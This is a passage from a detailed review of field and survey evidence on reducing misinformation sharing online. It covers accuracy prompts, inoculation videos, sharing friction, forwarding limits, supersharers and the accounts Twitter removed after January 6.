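Lin and colleagues (2024) tested prompts at a much larger scale, in two trials that delivered them as advertisements. Researchers at Meta ran the Facebook trial, with 33,043,471 American users, in January and February 2023. For a random half, Facebook replaced an average of 3.2 ads per user over three weeks with accuracy prompts: an image with tips, a nine-second video, or an ad drawn at random from a small set. The other half saw ordinary ads. The researchers counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of Facebook users or Facebook's own classifier had flagged it. This let them judge individual posts, including those without links, whereas most studies can only judge websites.

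An academic team ran the Twitter trial as four experiments between October 2021 and April 2022. Three of them covered 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality sites, tweets about the "deep state," or hashtags from the 2022 truckers' protest in Canada. Treated users were meant to see about three ads a day for 8 to 22 days, drawn from 50 videos. The fourth experiment covered 81,290 less active users who had shared low-quality links, but not recently.

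| Users | Period | Change in misinformation sharing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, everyone | Hour after first prompt | −1.8% | −3.3% to −0.3% |
| Facebook, recent sharers | Hour after first prompt | −2.6% | −4.4% to −0.8% |
| Twitter, three experiments, everyone assigned | 8 to 22 days | −3.7% | −6.0% to −1.3% |
| Twitter, same experiments, users who saw an ad | 8 to 22 days | −6.3% | −10.1% to −2.3% |
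| Twitter, fourth experiment, everyone assigned | 12 days | +1.6% | −0.6% to +3.9% |
| Twitter, all four, everyone assigned | 8 to 22 days | −0.8% | −2.5% to +0.8% |

The Facebook rows show the change in the chance that a user shared any misinformation, and the Twitter rows show the change in the number of low-quality retweets or protest hashtags.

The Facebook effect is tiny in absolute terms. Among people who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, about 2.2 percent of the control group shared some in the hour that Lin and colleagues examined. The prompt lowered that by 0.057 percentage points, or one person in about 1,750. It had no detectable effect on the other 93.5 percent of the sample. Judging from the difference between the first two rows, they accounted for about a third of the people who shared misinformation in that hour.

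Over the full three weeks, the Facebook trial found no detectable effect, even among recent sharers. The estimate was a fall of 0.02 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 0.059 to a rise of 0.019. The most likely reason is that a prompt wears off quickly and 3.2 prompts in three weeks are too few. The measure is also blunt over such a long period, because somebody who skips one false post on Monday but shares another on Thursday still counts as a sharer.

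The 3.7 percent effect on Twitter is an intention-to-treat estimate, which averages over everyone assigned to the prompts, including those who never saw one. Only about 60 percent of the treated users in the three experiments were shown an ad. If the prompts had no effect on the rest, the effect on those who saw one was about 1/0.6 times as large, or 6.3 percent. The larger figure tends to get quoted, but a platform or charity planning a campaign should expect something nearer 3.7 percent, because it can't make people see its ads.

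The fourth experiment's estimate points in the wrong direction, though not significantly, and the overall effect disappears if all four experiments are pooled. Lin and colleagues argue against pooling them because people who aren't about to share misinformation can't share less of it, the fourth group differed significantly from the other three, and Facebook showed the same pattern. Their argument is reasonable, but it limits the claim to campaigns that can identify recent sharers in advance. In one of the three successful experiments, the main outcome was the use of protest hashtags, which are political slogans and not necessarily false, though the results were similar when the researchers counted links to low-quality sites instead.

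These figures haven't changed since the preprint appeared in February 2024. Glauser's April 2026 article, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, still cites the preprint for the same 2.6 and 6.3 percent. Glauser says the Twitter figure, 6.3 percent, comes from a study of over 157,000 users, but that total includes the fourth experiment, which the 6.3 percent leaves out.

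### Teaching people to spot manipulation

An accuracy prompt reminds people of something they already value, while an inoculation video tries to teach them a skill. The video shows a weakened example of a manipulative technique, such as a scare story, and explains how to recognize it.

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested whether a 30-second video about emotional manipulation changes what people share. In two campaigns in 2021 and 2022, they targeted users from a list of 967,640 Twitter/X accounts with either that video or a control video about children's learning. They expected the first group to post and retweet less content that was angry or fearful and fewer links to unreliable sites, but found no meaningful difference. In the first campaign, about 0.47 percent of each group's tweets with links led to unreliable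 sites.

The most likely reason is that few people on the list saw the video. For privacy reasons, Twitter aimed the ads at only about 30 percent of the accounts that the researchers uploaded, without telling them which, and about a quarter of those saw a video, or roughly 7.5 percent of the list. Even if the video had cut sharing by 6.3 percent among those viewers, as the prompts did in Lin and colleagues' three successful experiments, the cut across the whole group would have been only about half a percent. The list may also have been poorly chosen, since it consisted of followers of people whose tweets had been flagged as misinformation, and many of these followers may seldom have shared any themselves. The study is therefore very weak evidence on whether inoculation reduces sharing, and weaker still on whether accuracy prompts do.

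Roozenbeek and colleagues compared changes in the two groups' retweets over several periods, from the whole span of their data down to one hour on either side of the campaign's start. They found significant effects in opposite directions depending on the period, and almost none at one hour. Someone who analysed only one period could therefore have reported a success or a backfire. A second statistical method produced small but significant increases in angry and sad retweets, whereas the first had pointed to decreases. With so few people treated, most of these effects were presumably noise.

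The criticism also applies to the one-hour Facebook result, because no theory predicts that a prompt's effect should last one hour but not six. In their favor, Lin and colleagues also reported the three-week result, and their Twitter experiments counted sharing over the whole campaign.

Inoculation does better on tests of recognizing misinformation techniques. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) aimed a 19-second video at 375,597 Instagram users in the UK aged 18 to 34. They later asked some users which technique a made-up headline used. Of those who had watched at least half of the video, 59.6 percent chose correctly, compared with 38.2 percent of the control group, and a gap of about 22 points remained five months later. An earlier campaign on YouTube produced gains of only 5 to 10 percent.

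The gap between treated and control users on Instagram probably overstates the ad's effect. Each group gave 403 answers to the poll, but it took 188,137 control users and only 45,285 treated users to get them, so treated users were about four times as likely to answer. People who watch half of an ad about manipulation and then take a quiz on it are probably unusually interested in the subject. The study didn't measure sharing.

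### Why field effects are smaller

Accuracy reminders cut the sharing of falsehoods by about 10 percent in the survey experiments and by 3.7 percent in the Twitter experiments with recent sharers. Delivery explains a good part of the difference. Everyone in a survey gets the prompt, but if an ad reaches only 60 percent of people, a 10 percent effect shrinks to 6 percent. Even that 60 percent includes people who scrolled past the ad without looking.

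Measurement error also makes the effect look smaller on Twitter than in surveys. A survey team knows which headlines are false because it chose them, whereas the Twitter team had to judge most retweets by the linked website. If a quarter of the retweets it counted as low quality were in fact accurate articles, and the prompt did not affect those, a true cut of 8 percent would look like 6 percent. Survey experiments also tend to use blatant falsehoods, while much of what circulates on a platform is more believable. Across 15 of the experiments that Pennycook and Rand pooled, the less plausible a headline seemed, the more a prompt reduced sharing of it. Finally, people may be poor at predicting what they would share.

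Interference between users, by contrast, hides part of a prompt's effect. For example, treated and untreated users might each have shared 100 false posts without a campaign. Suppose a prompt makes treated users 6 percent less likely to share whatever they see. Their followers then see fewer false posts, which reduces sharing in both groups by another 2 percent. Untreated users now share 98 posts and treated users about 92. The trial compares 92 with 98 and reports a cut of 6 percent, although treated users are sharing nearly 8 percent less than they would have without the campaign. The more closely the two groups follow each other, the more of the effect a trial misses, and protesters who use the same hashtags probably follow each other quite a lot. A trial that randomized whole communities would pick up more of the effect, but Lin and colleagues randomized individuals.

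How much accuracy reminders slow the spread of falsehoods in practice is unknown. Pennycook and colleagues found in simulations that networks can substantially amplify a prompt's effect, as a branching process predicts. But the measured effects, before any amplification, are well below the 10 percent nudge that cut a story's posts by about 26 percent in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model.

Prompts also lose their effect over time. In surveys the effect lasted for the 20 to 30 headlines of a session, though it was slightly stronger for the first four. On a platform, the next post competes with the prompt for the user's attention. Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that the effect of a single prompt lasts from several seconds to an hour, compared with days or weeks for inoculation games and quizzes. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory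 increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, found that inoculation also benefits from follow-up messages that refresh people's memory.

An accuracy campaign therefore has to keep running. The Twitter users were scheduled to see about as many prompts in a day as the Facebook users saw in three weeks, and the effect did not appear to fade during the campaign. The variety of videos may have helped, because people learn to ignore ads they have seen before. At the Instagram video's price of $8.25 per thousand showings, three prompts a day would cost about $9 per user per year. Lin and colleagues suggest that pop-ups would be harder to ignore than ads, and some platforms have gone further, with prompts that interrupt users as they share.

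### Sincere belief and party loyalty

Critics of prompts doubt that inattention is the main problem. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research that found partisan motives behind most sharing of misinformation, and other research that traced much of it to habit. On this view, only a small group shares falsehoods by accident, and a prompt can influence only those in the group who notice it, absorb it, and then, before its effect wears off, see a false post they would otherwise have shared. In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) argue that platforms should change the feedback they give, so that users earn signs of trust as well as likes. This makes sense if people share out of habit because sharing brings rewards.

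The evidence that accuracy prompts work across party lines is stronger than critics expected. Pennycook and Rand found that prompts worked better on headlines that favored a participant's own party than on other headlines. In their more representative samples, Republicans and Democrats responded about equally, though Republicans responded less in samples from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. The Twitter ads also worked about equally well for both parties. Several of the researchers who disagreed about this then ran a joint analysis of 21 studies and 27,828 participants, Martel, Rathje and colleagues' *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. Prompts improved sharing discernment in all 70 versions of the statistical model.

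Survey experiments settle whether prompts have an effect in surveys, but not how much misinformation people share through inattention on real platforms. If inattention accounted for about half of it, as in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, a reminder that everyone noticed every time would cut sharing of misinformation by about half. The field trials found a reduction of at most 6.3 percent. Perhaps inattention is common and an ad does little to correct it, or perhaps inattention is rare and the ads already reached most of the people it affects. Either would explain the small effect. A much stronger prompt would distinguish them, because it could increase the effect several times over only if inattention is common.

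The objection that people may sincerely believe the falsehoods they share is harder to answer, and advocates of prompts largely accept it. A prompt only gets people to use the judgment they already have. Pennycook and Rand write that if most of a group believes a false claim, prompts will not make that group more discerning. None of these trials looked separately at synthetic content, and reminders may be especially likely to fail on a good fake. If Ana asks herself whether the clip of the water company's head is real, and it looks and sounds real, she may well decide that it is accurate and share it.

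## Does making sharing slower or harder work better than a reminder?

A reminder does little for Ana if she sincerely believes that the clip of the water company's head is real. Friction, a design change that makes sharing slower or harder, could still stop her because some kinds don't depend on her judgment. She might give up because sharing takes an extra tap, or the app might let her send the clip to only one group. Friction also acts while she is sharing, whereas she has to see an accuracy advertisement beforehand and remember it.

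In a review for the US Agency for International Development, *Interventions to Counter Misinformation*, Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) examined 176 randomized tests and found that accuracy prompts and friction both help people tell true information from false. But "friction" covers measures as different as a question on the screen and a cap on forwarding, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

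### A question before the share

Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, had 501 Americans rate how likely they were to share 24 political headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 1 ("not at all likely") to 6. About half first had to explain how they knew each headline was true or false. They rated the false headlines 1.79 on average, compared with 2.11 in the control group, which is 29 percent lower when measured from the bottom of the scale. Scores for true headlines hardly differed (2.20 and 2.17).

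The effect was about twice as large for false headlines that participants were seeing for the first time as for ones they had seen earlier in the study. A platform would therefore do best to ask for a justification when a user first sees a post, but few people would write one for every post in their feed. Fazio also can't say why the task worked. It slowed people down, but it also made them think about what they knew and suggested that accuracy mattered, so it was partly a strong reminder.

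Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, all Facebook employees, describe a randomized trial on Facebook users in *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (2022). When someone pressed "Share" on a link about COVID-19, a pop-up gave basic facts about the linked website, pointed to Facebook's COVID-19 information page, and offered two buttons, "Continue" and "Go back." Users abandoned 45.82 percent of these shares.

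That figure is far larger than anything in the trials of reminders, but it doesn't measure the reduction in sharing. Users pressed "Go back" in only 4.51 percent of cases. In the rest they tapped outside the pop-up, and some may have tried again. People also abandon shares when there is no pop-up, and Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues don't report how often the control group did so.

The trial's figures for exposure are more useful. In the group that got the pop-up, views of posts that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation fell by 5.25 percent, and by 12.90 percent for health links. This is puzzling because a pop-up on outgoing shares should mainly protect a user's friends, but these figures cover what the users themselves saw. Perhaps the ranking system shows users fewer similar posts after they abandon a share. If so, any benefit to friends would be additional, and the trial would have missed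 most of it.

The pop-up also became less effective as users saw it repeatedly. Among those who saw it at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first and tenth viewings, leveling off at around the fifth. It still had one advantage over a reminder, because everyone who tried to share a COVID-19 link saw it, while many of the users assigned to Lin and colleagues' Twitter ads never saw one.

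Twitter tried two prompts in 2020. One asked users whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it. According to Twitter's figures in TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective*, people opened articles 40 percent more often after seeing the prompt, and 33 percent more people opened an article before retweeting it. Twitter added that some people then decided not to retweet, but it didn't say how many. This kind of prompt wouldn't help with the water clip because there is no article to open.

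The other prompt came in October, shortly before the US election. When users pressed the retweet button, Twitter encouraged them to add a comment, which turns a retweet into a "quote tweet." Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reported that retweets fell 23 percent and quote tweets rose 26 percent, while the two combined fell 20 percent. These numbers imply that quote tweets made up about 6 percent of sharing before the prompt. Out of every 100 shares, then, about 22 retweets disappeared and fewer than two new quote tweets replaced them. The prompt, which was meant to get people to add a thought, mostly reduced sharing.

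Twitter compared sharing before and after the change, in the weeks around an election, so other causes may explain part of the drop. Twitter also did not specify how much misinformation the prompt had stopped, according to BloombergQuint's *Twitter Says Changes Curbed Spread of Election Misinformation*.

The 20 percent figure and the 3.7 percent from Lin and colleagues' Twitter ads measure different things, so they don't show that friction is five times as strong as a reminder. Twitter changed the button for everybody, so its figure includes reshares that people had no chance to make because someone earlier hadn't reshared the post. In the branching model, if R is 0.5, total reshares fall by 20 percent when people become only 11 percent less likely to share each post. If R is 0.78, the value that best matched Bak-Coleman and colleagues' simulations, a 5 percent change is enough. The effect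 on people who actually saw an accuracy ad was about that size, at 6.3 percent. The quote prompt may therefore have changed individual decisions no more than a reminder does, and reduced sharing more because it reached everyone.

### Having to vouch for a post

A platform could instead let people share only posts they have declared to be true. *Self-certification* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three experiments with simulated social media. Participants were trying to gain followers, and they gained some for every news post they shared, whether it was true or false. They could also lie when declaring a post true.

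In the first experiment, 149 Americans saw 20 posts about the war in Ukraine. Compared with no intervention, mandatory vouching widened the gap between the share rates for true and false posts by 17 percentage points. Asking people to rate each post's accuracy widened it by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Overall sharing fell by 15 points under the vouching rule. Since half the posts were false, this implies that sharing of false posts fell by about 23 points and sharing of true posts by about 7, presumably because people misjudged some true posts and so couldn't share them.

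The advantage shrank when people cared about the subject. For the second experiment, Howe and colleagues chose partisan posts that an earlier group had been especially keen to share, and recruited 200 Republicans and 200 Democrats. Vouching alone widened the gap by only 7 points. Participants seemed to be vouching honestly, since they believed almost 40 percent of the false posts. Telling them which posts were false didn't help significantly on its own, because they shared many of those posts anyway. The two measures together widened the gap by 29 points.

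A third experiment, with 434 people, tested a version that a platform might realistically adopt. It interrupted people only when they tried to share a post that most earlier participants had judged false, told them about that judgment, and asked whether they believed the post was accurate. The gap widened by 23 points, while the usual one-headline accuracy prompt had no detectable effect. However, Howe and colleagues used only posts that most earlier participants had judged correctly. On a real platform, the majority would sometimes be wrong, and there would be no majority judgment yet on a clip generated an hour ago.

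Attaching money to the promise makes it stronger. To imitate a platform that rewards engagement, Nichols (2025), in *Truth warrants*, paid 1,490 social media users 5 cents for each interesting headline they shared and charged them 5 cents for each boring one, whether or not it was true. Participants with no other option shared about 44 percent of the false headlines and 34 percent of the true ones. Others could also mark a headline as true when sharing it, gaining 10 cents if they were right and losing 10 cents if they were wrong. In that group, sharing of false headlines fell by 8 percentage points and sharing of true ones rose by 24, though the 10-cent bonus accounts for part of that rise.

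A third group could vouch for headlines without any money at stake. They shared more true headlines, but just as many false ones. Vouching was also free in Howe and colleagues' experiments, but there it reduced the sharing of falsehoods. This is probably because Howe's team blocked every post that a participant would not vouch for, whereas Nichols's participants could always share without vouching.

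Neither design would stop Ana from sharing the water clip, because she would sincerely vouch for it. If she had to stake money on it, she might check it first, but only if she had a way to.

### Limits on forwarding

Forwarding limits don't require anyone to judge a message. WhatsApp introduced them to slow the spread of viral messages, particularly in India, where misinformation had contributed to violence, including lynchings. *The case against efficiency*, a review of research on friction by Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), describes a study by Melo and colleagues that used an epidemic model and data from public WhatsApp groups. In the model, forwarding limits and smaller groups slowed a message's spread and, if strict enough, reduced how many people it reached.

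The present limits are not that strict, because they apply to each user rather than to each group. The groups in Liu and colleagues' data from Uttar Pradesh had a median of 104 members. Even if each member could forward a message to only one new group, four members could match the 3.7 further groups that a typical misinformation message reached. The message's spread would grow unless fewer than one member in a hundred forwarded it. A per-user cap mostly stops a few people from flooding dozens of groups, and it gives others more time to notice and correct a falsehood.

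Jackson, Malladi and McAdams make the more ambitious argument that limits on sharing can raise the ratio of true messages to false ones as well as reduce the number of messages. The limits can be on depth (how many times people can pass a message on) or breadth (how many people each person can send it to). Their model assumes that a message can change each time someone passes it on, by accident or on purpose. Garland and colleagues summarize the model, as does *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023).

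Limiting how far or how widely a message can be forwarded can raise the share of copies that are accurate. In a made-up example, one person starts with a true message, everyone who has it sends it to three others, and each forwarding has a 10 percent chance of permanently corrupting it. After five steps, 363 copies have gone out, and 62 percent are accurate. Two thirds of the copies come from the last step, where only 59 percent are accurate. If the platform stops the message after two steps, only 12 copies go out, but 83 percent are accurate. Limiting the number of recipients also helps, because a smaller share of the copies has been forwarded many times. After five steps, 65 percent of copies are accurate if each person can send the message to only two others, and 74 percent are if each can send it to only one.

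The argument applies to rumors that people retell, and perhaps to screenshots that pick up new captions as people share them. It doesn't apply to the water clip, which was false from the start and which WhatsApp copies exactly. A cap reduces the spread of messages like that only as much as it reduces the spread of everything else.

### Whether less sharing means better posts

Jahn and colleagues examined the same question with SimSoM, a deliberately simplified simulator of social media. It has 1,000 simulated users, a few of whom have very many followers. Each user's feed holds the 15 most recent posts from the accounts they follow, to represent limited attention. When a user acts, they are equally likely to write a new post or reshare one from their feed.

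Every post has a quality and an appeal, both between 0 and 1. The simulator draws the two values independently and makes low ones more likely, so the average for each is one third. Users can't perceive quality. They choose what to reshare with probability

P(m) = e(m) / Σe(j)

where e(m) is the appeal of post m and the sum covers all the posts in the feed. A post with twice the appeal is therefore twice as likely to go further.

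Friction blocks a reshare with probability f, as though the user had decided against it or failed a short quiz. Users who have seen the prompt may also learn from it. On each later reshare, they have a probability ℓ of choosing what to share in proportion to quality instead of appeal.

Without learning, friction cut the number of posts but left their average quality unchanged. With learning, friction of f = 0.1, which blocks 5 percent of all actions, raised average quality to about 0.41 when ℓ was 0.5 and about 0.47 when ℓ was 1, an increase of more than a third. More friction didn't raise quality further, because people can't apply what they have learned if the system keeps blocking them.

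Both results depend heavily on assumptions. In SimSoM, friction alone can't improve quality because it blocks posts regardless of quality, and a post's appeal is unrelated to its quality. Uniform friction would improve the mix if false posts spread further than true ones. Suppose false posts have an R of 0.9 and true ones an R of 0.5, so their cascades average 10 posts and 2. If 10 percent of sharers hold back, the averages fall to 5.26 and 1.82, and the ratio of false to true posts drops from five to one to less than three to one. In Uttar Pradesh, however, viral misinformation and ordinary viral messages spread almost equally well, so uniform friction there would have changed the mix very little.

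Jahn and colleagues also assumed that quizzes teach people to recognize quality, and calculated what would happen if they did. The 10 percent friction rate affects more users than it might suggest, because users in the simulator count as exposed permanently once they have seen the prompt. After 22 attempts to reshare, 90 percent of users would have seen it at least once. From then on, the result depends mostly on ℓ, the chance that a lesson affects any given decision, and the model can't be used to find a realistic value for it.

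Jahn and colleagues proposed an experiment in 2023 that could test this. Randomly chosen users would answer short questions about a platform's rules, including those on misinformation, before sharing or liking a post. The researchers would then compare engagement with good and bad posts. In November 2025, when the model appeared in a journal, the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* still described the field study as the next step. If no large platform agrees to take part, the team plans to use a simulated one. No results appear to have been published since.

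### A feed without reshares

The strongest possible friction on resharing is to stop reshares from reaching anyone. Guess and colleagues came close to this in a 2020 experiment, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, that removed reshares from participants' Facebook feeds. The experiment comes closest to testing what a person would see if their friends never reshared anything.

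Exposure to untrustworthy sources fell by less than a third, so most of that content must have reached people some other way or replaced the removed reshares. Resharing therefore affects what people see, but removing it entirely did not detectably change their political views.

The experiment may understate what universal restraint would do. Other Facebook users kept resharing, so false posts still got the engagement that helps a ranking system promote them. The participants' friends still saw the reshares and could talk about them. As Pisani and colleagues note in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Guess and colleagues measured outcomes only for individuals, so they could not observe effects on the debate as a whole.

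However, much of Facebook's main Feed now consists of recommended posts from strangers. Removing reshares would leave these in place, so the same experiment might reduce exposure less today.

### What friction costs, and who pays

Most of what people share is not misinformation, so friction that treats all posts alike, as the quote prompt did, mostly holds back harmless ones. In the 2020 Facebook experiments, 2.6 percent of the average feed came from untrustworthy sources. If reshares have the same mix, cutting them all equally stops about 37 other posts for each one from an untrustworthy source, and those 37 might include a genuine warning from the water company.

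Adding friction to only some posts interferes less with ordinary sharing. Facebook's COVID-19 pop-up reduced views of all links by 0.44 percent, about a twelfth of the reduction for confirmed misinformation. But someone first has to decide which posts should trigger the pop-up. Facebook chose them by topic, which software can recognize quickly, without judging whether they were true. A rule like that covers a synthetic clip about COVID-19 before any fact-checker has seen it, but it misses the clip about tap water unless someone has already included that topic.

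Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, made posting harder after complaints of racial profiling in posts about suspicious people. It replaced a free text box with a series of questions about what the person was doing, and refused descriptions that gave only a race. Garland and colleagues report that racial profiling fell by 75 percent, while the number of people who abandoned their reports halfway rose by 50 percent. The company never published its studies of the change, though former employees confirmed them. Some of the abandoned reports may have been accurate.

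Most large social networks depend on advertising, and Garland and colleagues argue that the companies therefore make posting and sharing as effortless as they can. Twitter had long tried to make sharing fast and easy, as MPR News noted in *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020), when the quote prompt was still in place. Twitter dropped the prompt on December 16, 2020, a month after crediting it with slowing misleading information. The company explained that the prompt hadn't produced more thoughtful comments, since 45 percent of quote tweets consisted of a single word and 70 percent had fewer than 25 characters. In *Twitter stops prompting quote tweets, says most users didn't add much*, Neowin suspected that the 20 percent drop in sharing mattered more to the decision.

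Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, want governments to require some friction by law. The title refers to a US constitutional doctrine that lets the state regulate when, where and how people speak, as long as the rule does not depend on what they say. A short delay before every reshare might pass that test. A pop-up that appears only on posts about vaccines would be much harder to defend. The friction that is easiest to require by law therefore also holds back the largest number of true posts, because it applies to every post.

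## Does it matter who holds back?

A delay before every reshare would slow everyone on a platform, although most people seldom share anything false. Misinformation comes disproportionately from a small group of very active users, often called supersharers.

### How few people do most of the sharing

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched voter records to Twitter accounts to study real people. They followed 16,442 accounts from August to early December 2016 and counted links to "fake news" sites, which look like news outlets but lack their editorial checks. Only about 16 accounts, or 0.1 percent of the sample, posted 79.8 percent of those links, so including a few different people could have changed the figure noticeably. Exposure was also concentrated, with 1 percent of users receiving 80 percent of the fake news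 that came from accounts they followed.

*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) confirmed the pattern in a much larger sample of 664,391 registered US voters who were active on Twitter between August and November 2020. Of these, 2,107 people, or 0.3 percent, posted 80 percent of the links to fake news sites. The average supersharer posted 2.8 of these links a day, while the average user posted about one every 100 days.

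Supersharers also had more followers, with a median of 1,148 compared with 163 for the whole sample, and 5.2 percent of the sample followed at least one of them. They supplied 24.4 percent of the fake news that their average follower could have seen from followed accounts. Both percentages are probably too low, because the study couldn't identify supersharers outside its sample, which covered only a few percent of American Twitter users.

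Grinberg and colleagues suspected that many of the supersharers they studied used software to post. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues looked for automation among supersharers in 2020 and found little. At most 7.1 percent appeared to be bots, and about three quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, apparently made by hand. The supersharers' average age was 58, and 59 percent were women.

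Both studies classify a story as fake news by the website that published it, not by whether the story itself is false. *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024) reports that only 17 of 50 tweets linking to fake news sites could be traced to a falsehood that fact-checkers had documented, compared with one of 50 tweets linking to other sites. Many of the other 33 stories may have been misleading in ways that no fact-checker had examined, but "80 percent of fake news" doesn't mean 80 percent of false claims. The counts also leave out posts without links, and Twitter's users have changed a great deal since 2020.

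### AI-generated images in 2024

In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied posts about the US election from July to September 2024, ending about five weeks before the vote. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified about 12 percent of the images as AI-generated. Ten percent of image sharers accounted for 80 percent of the images classified this way.

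The sharing of AI images is less concentrated than the 10 percent figure suggests, and less concentrated than the sharing of fake news. The 10 percent must refer to the roughly 379,000 users who shared any image. If it referred only to those who shared AI images, there would not be enough AI images left for each of the others to have posted one. The group responsible for most AI images was therefore about 38,000 people, more than four in ten of the roughly 88,000 who shared at least one.

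Detection errors may make the sharing of AI-generated images look more widespread than it was, because the errors would be scattered among ordinary users. If GPT-4o wrongly marked 4 percent of the images that were not AI-generated, which would be consistent with its accuracy in testing, nearly three in ten of the images it marked would be mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also identified 128 "superspreaders" who had posted many AI images and received many retweets for them. Of these, 82.8 percent subscribed to X Premium, which gives subscribers priority in replies and searches. Among the 88 whose politics were clear from their profiles, 64 leaned right. The superspreaders also scored higher than other users on Botometer, a tool that estimates whether an account is automated. This is weak evidence of automation, since Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that only about 7 percent of the supersharers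 with high Botometer scores looked automated when a person checked them.

None of this shows who spreads synthetic misinformation, since Chen and colleagues didn't assess whether the images were misleading. They counted an obviously invented cartoon of a candidate the same as a fake photograph.

### When the careful majority stops

Suppose 1,000 users share false posts 1,000 times in a month. A hundred of them account for 800 of the shares, and the other 900 account for 200. If all 900 stopped, sharing would fall by only 20 percent. Persuading 25 typical members of the heavy-sharing group to stop would have the same effect.

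The 900 lighter sharers matter even less if the heavy sharers have larger audiences. In 2020 the median supersharer had about three times as many followers as the median person who shared fake news less often. At that ratio, the 900 would account for only about 8 percent of the potential audience.

A 20 percent cut in sharing would still be worthwhile, since a cut of that size removed about 40 percent of a story's posts in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' simulations. But all of the 900 would have to take the advice to achieve it. If one in ten did, sharing would fall by 2 percent.

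The real distribution in 2020 was more extreme. About 98 percent of the voters Baribi-Bartov and colleagues studied posted no more than two links to fake news sites in four months. Most of them had no such links to hold back, which is probably also why Facebook's accuracy prompts had no detectable effect on people who had not recently shared misinformation.

People who follow advice about sharing were probably careful already. Supersharers are probably the least likely to follow it, though nobody has measured this directly. Somebody who posts roughly 16 political links a day for months isn't sharing falsehoods through a moment's inattention. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues don't know whether supersharers are political activists, honestly mistaken or trying to deceive. A reminder about accuracy could help only some of those who are honestly mistaken.

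### The accounts Twitter removed in January 2021

A platform can stop supersharers without persuading them. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts in a few days, including President Trump's. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), Stefan McCabe and colleagues tracked the links that a large sample of American users shared before and after the removals. They also looked separately at people who had followed a removed account and people who left Twitter voluntarily.

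Twitter removed 1,361 of the sample's 599,686 users, or about one in 440. According to Scimex, these users had shared 24.13 percent of the sample's misinformation, so removing them could by itself have cut the total by about a quarter if nobody had replaced them. Of the remaining users, 26.4 percent had followed at least one removed account. These followers retweeted less misinformation afterward, as one would expect if they had been getting some of it from the removed accounts.

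Other heavy sharers left too. George Washington University's *New Study Finds Banning Fake News Traffickers Online Improved Public Discourse* (2024) reports that the sample contained about 600 supersharers before the removals and fewer than half as many afterward. The number of users sharing material from QAnon, a conspiracy movement, fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks. Some of these people chose to leave, but an advice campaign could hardly have produced such a large drop so quickly.

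It is unclear how much of the decline the removals caused. Much of the misinformation at the time claimed that Trump had won the election. Congress confirmed his defeat hours after the attack, and Joe Biden took office two weeks later, so the story would probably have faded anyway. The attack may also have made some people unwilling to repeat it. According to Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, McCabe and colleagues say they could not reliably measure the size of the effect. Comparing followers with non-followers doesn't fully separate these causes, because the followers had been sharing more misinformation to begin with and the end of the story would have affected them more.

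Comparing Twitter with a platform that had no mass ban could help separate the two causes. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, matched 762 Twitter users to Reddit accounts that had shared politically similar news during 2020. After the ban, the Twitter users' links became more partisan at first, then drifted back toward the center, probably returning to their earlier level within weeks. The Reddit users' links became less partisan immediately. Reddit made no comparable removals, so the events of January were apparently enough to change what people shared. But the study measured the political slant of the linked sites, not whether the stories were true.

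The evidence against removals comes from tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* covers more than 400 million tweets from 2020 to 2022, sorted into communities of accounts that retweeted one another. After the January 2021 removals, the community that had included Trump produced a much smaller share of the tweets, but neighboring communities took up the subject. From March 2021, when Twitter also began suspending accounts after repeated strikes for medical misinformation, the odds that a tweet came from right-wing influencers were 3.6 times the level forecast from earlier trends, and the odds for right-wing commentators were 2.7 times the forecast. Both groups also got more retweets per follower than forecast.

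Vaccine-skeptical communities' share of the tweets rose from about 25 percent to about 60 percent by the end of 2022. Some of that rise may have come from other people losing interest in vaccines once they had been vaccinated and tweeting less about them, so the researchers don't claim that the removals caused the increase. Their results may also be consistent with those of McCabe and colleagues, who measured links to misinformation on any subject over a shorter period. Removing accounts may have reduced misinformation for some weeks without stopping other accounts from taking over one long-running topic.

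### What Twitter and X did next

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found in December 2021 that Twitter had suspended 23 percent of the supersharers they studied, and that 85 percent of those suspensions came in January, two months after the election. Nearly two thirds of the supersharers were still posting.

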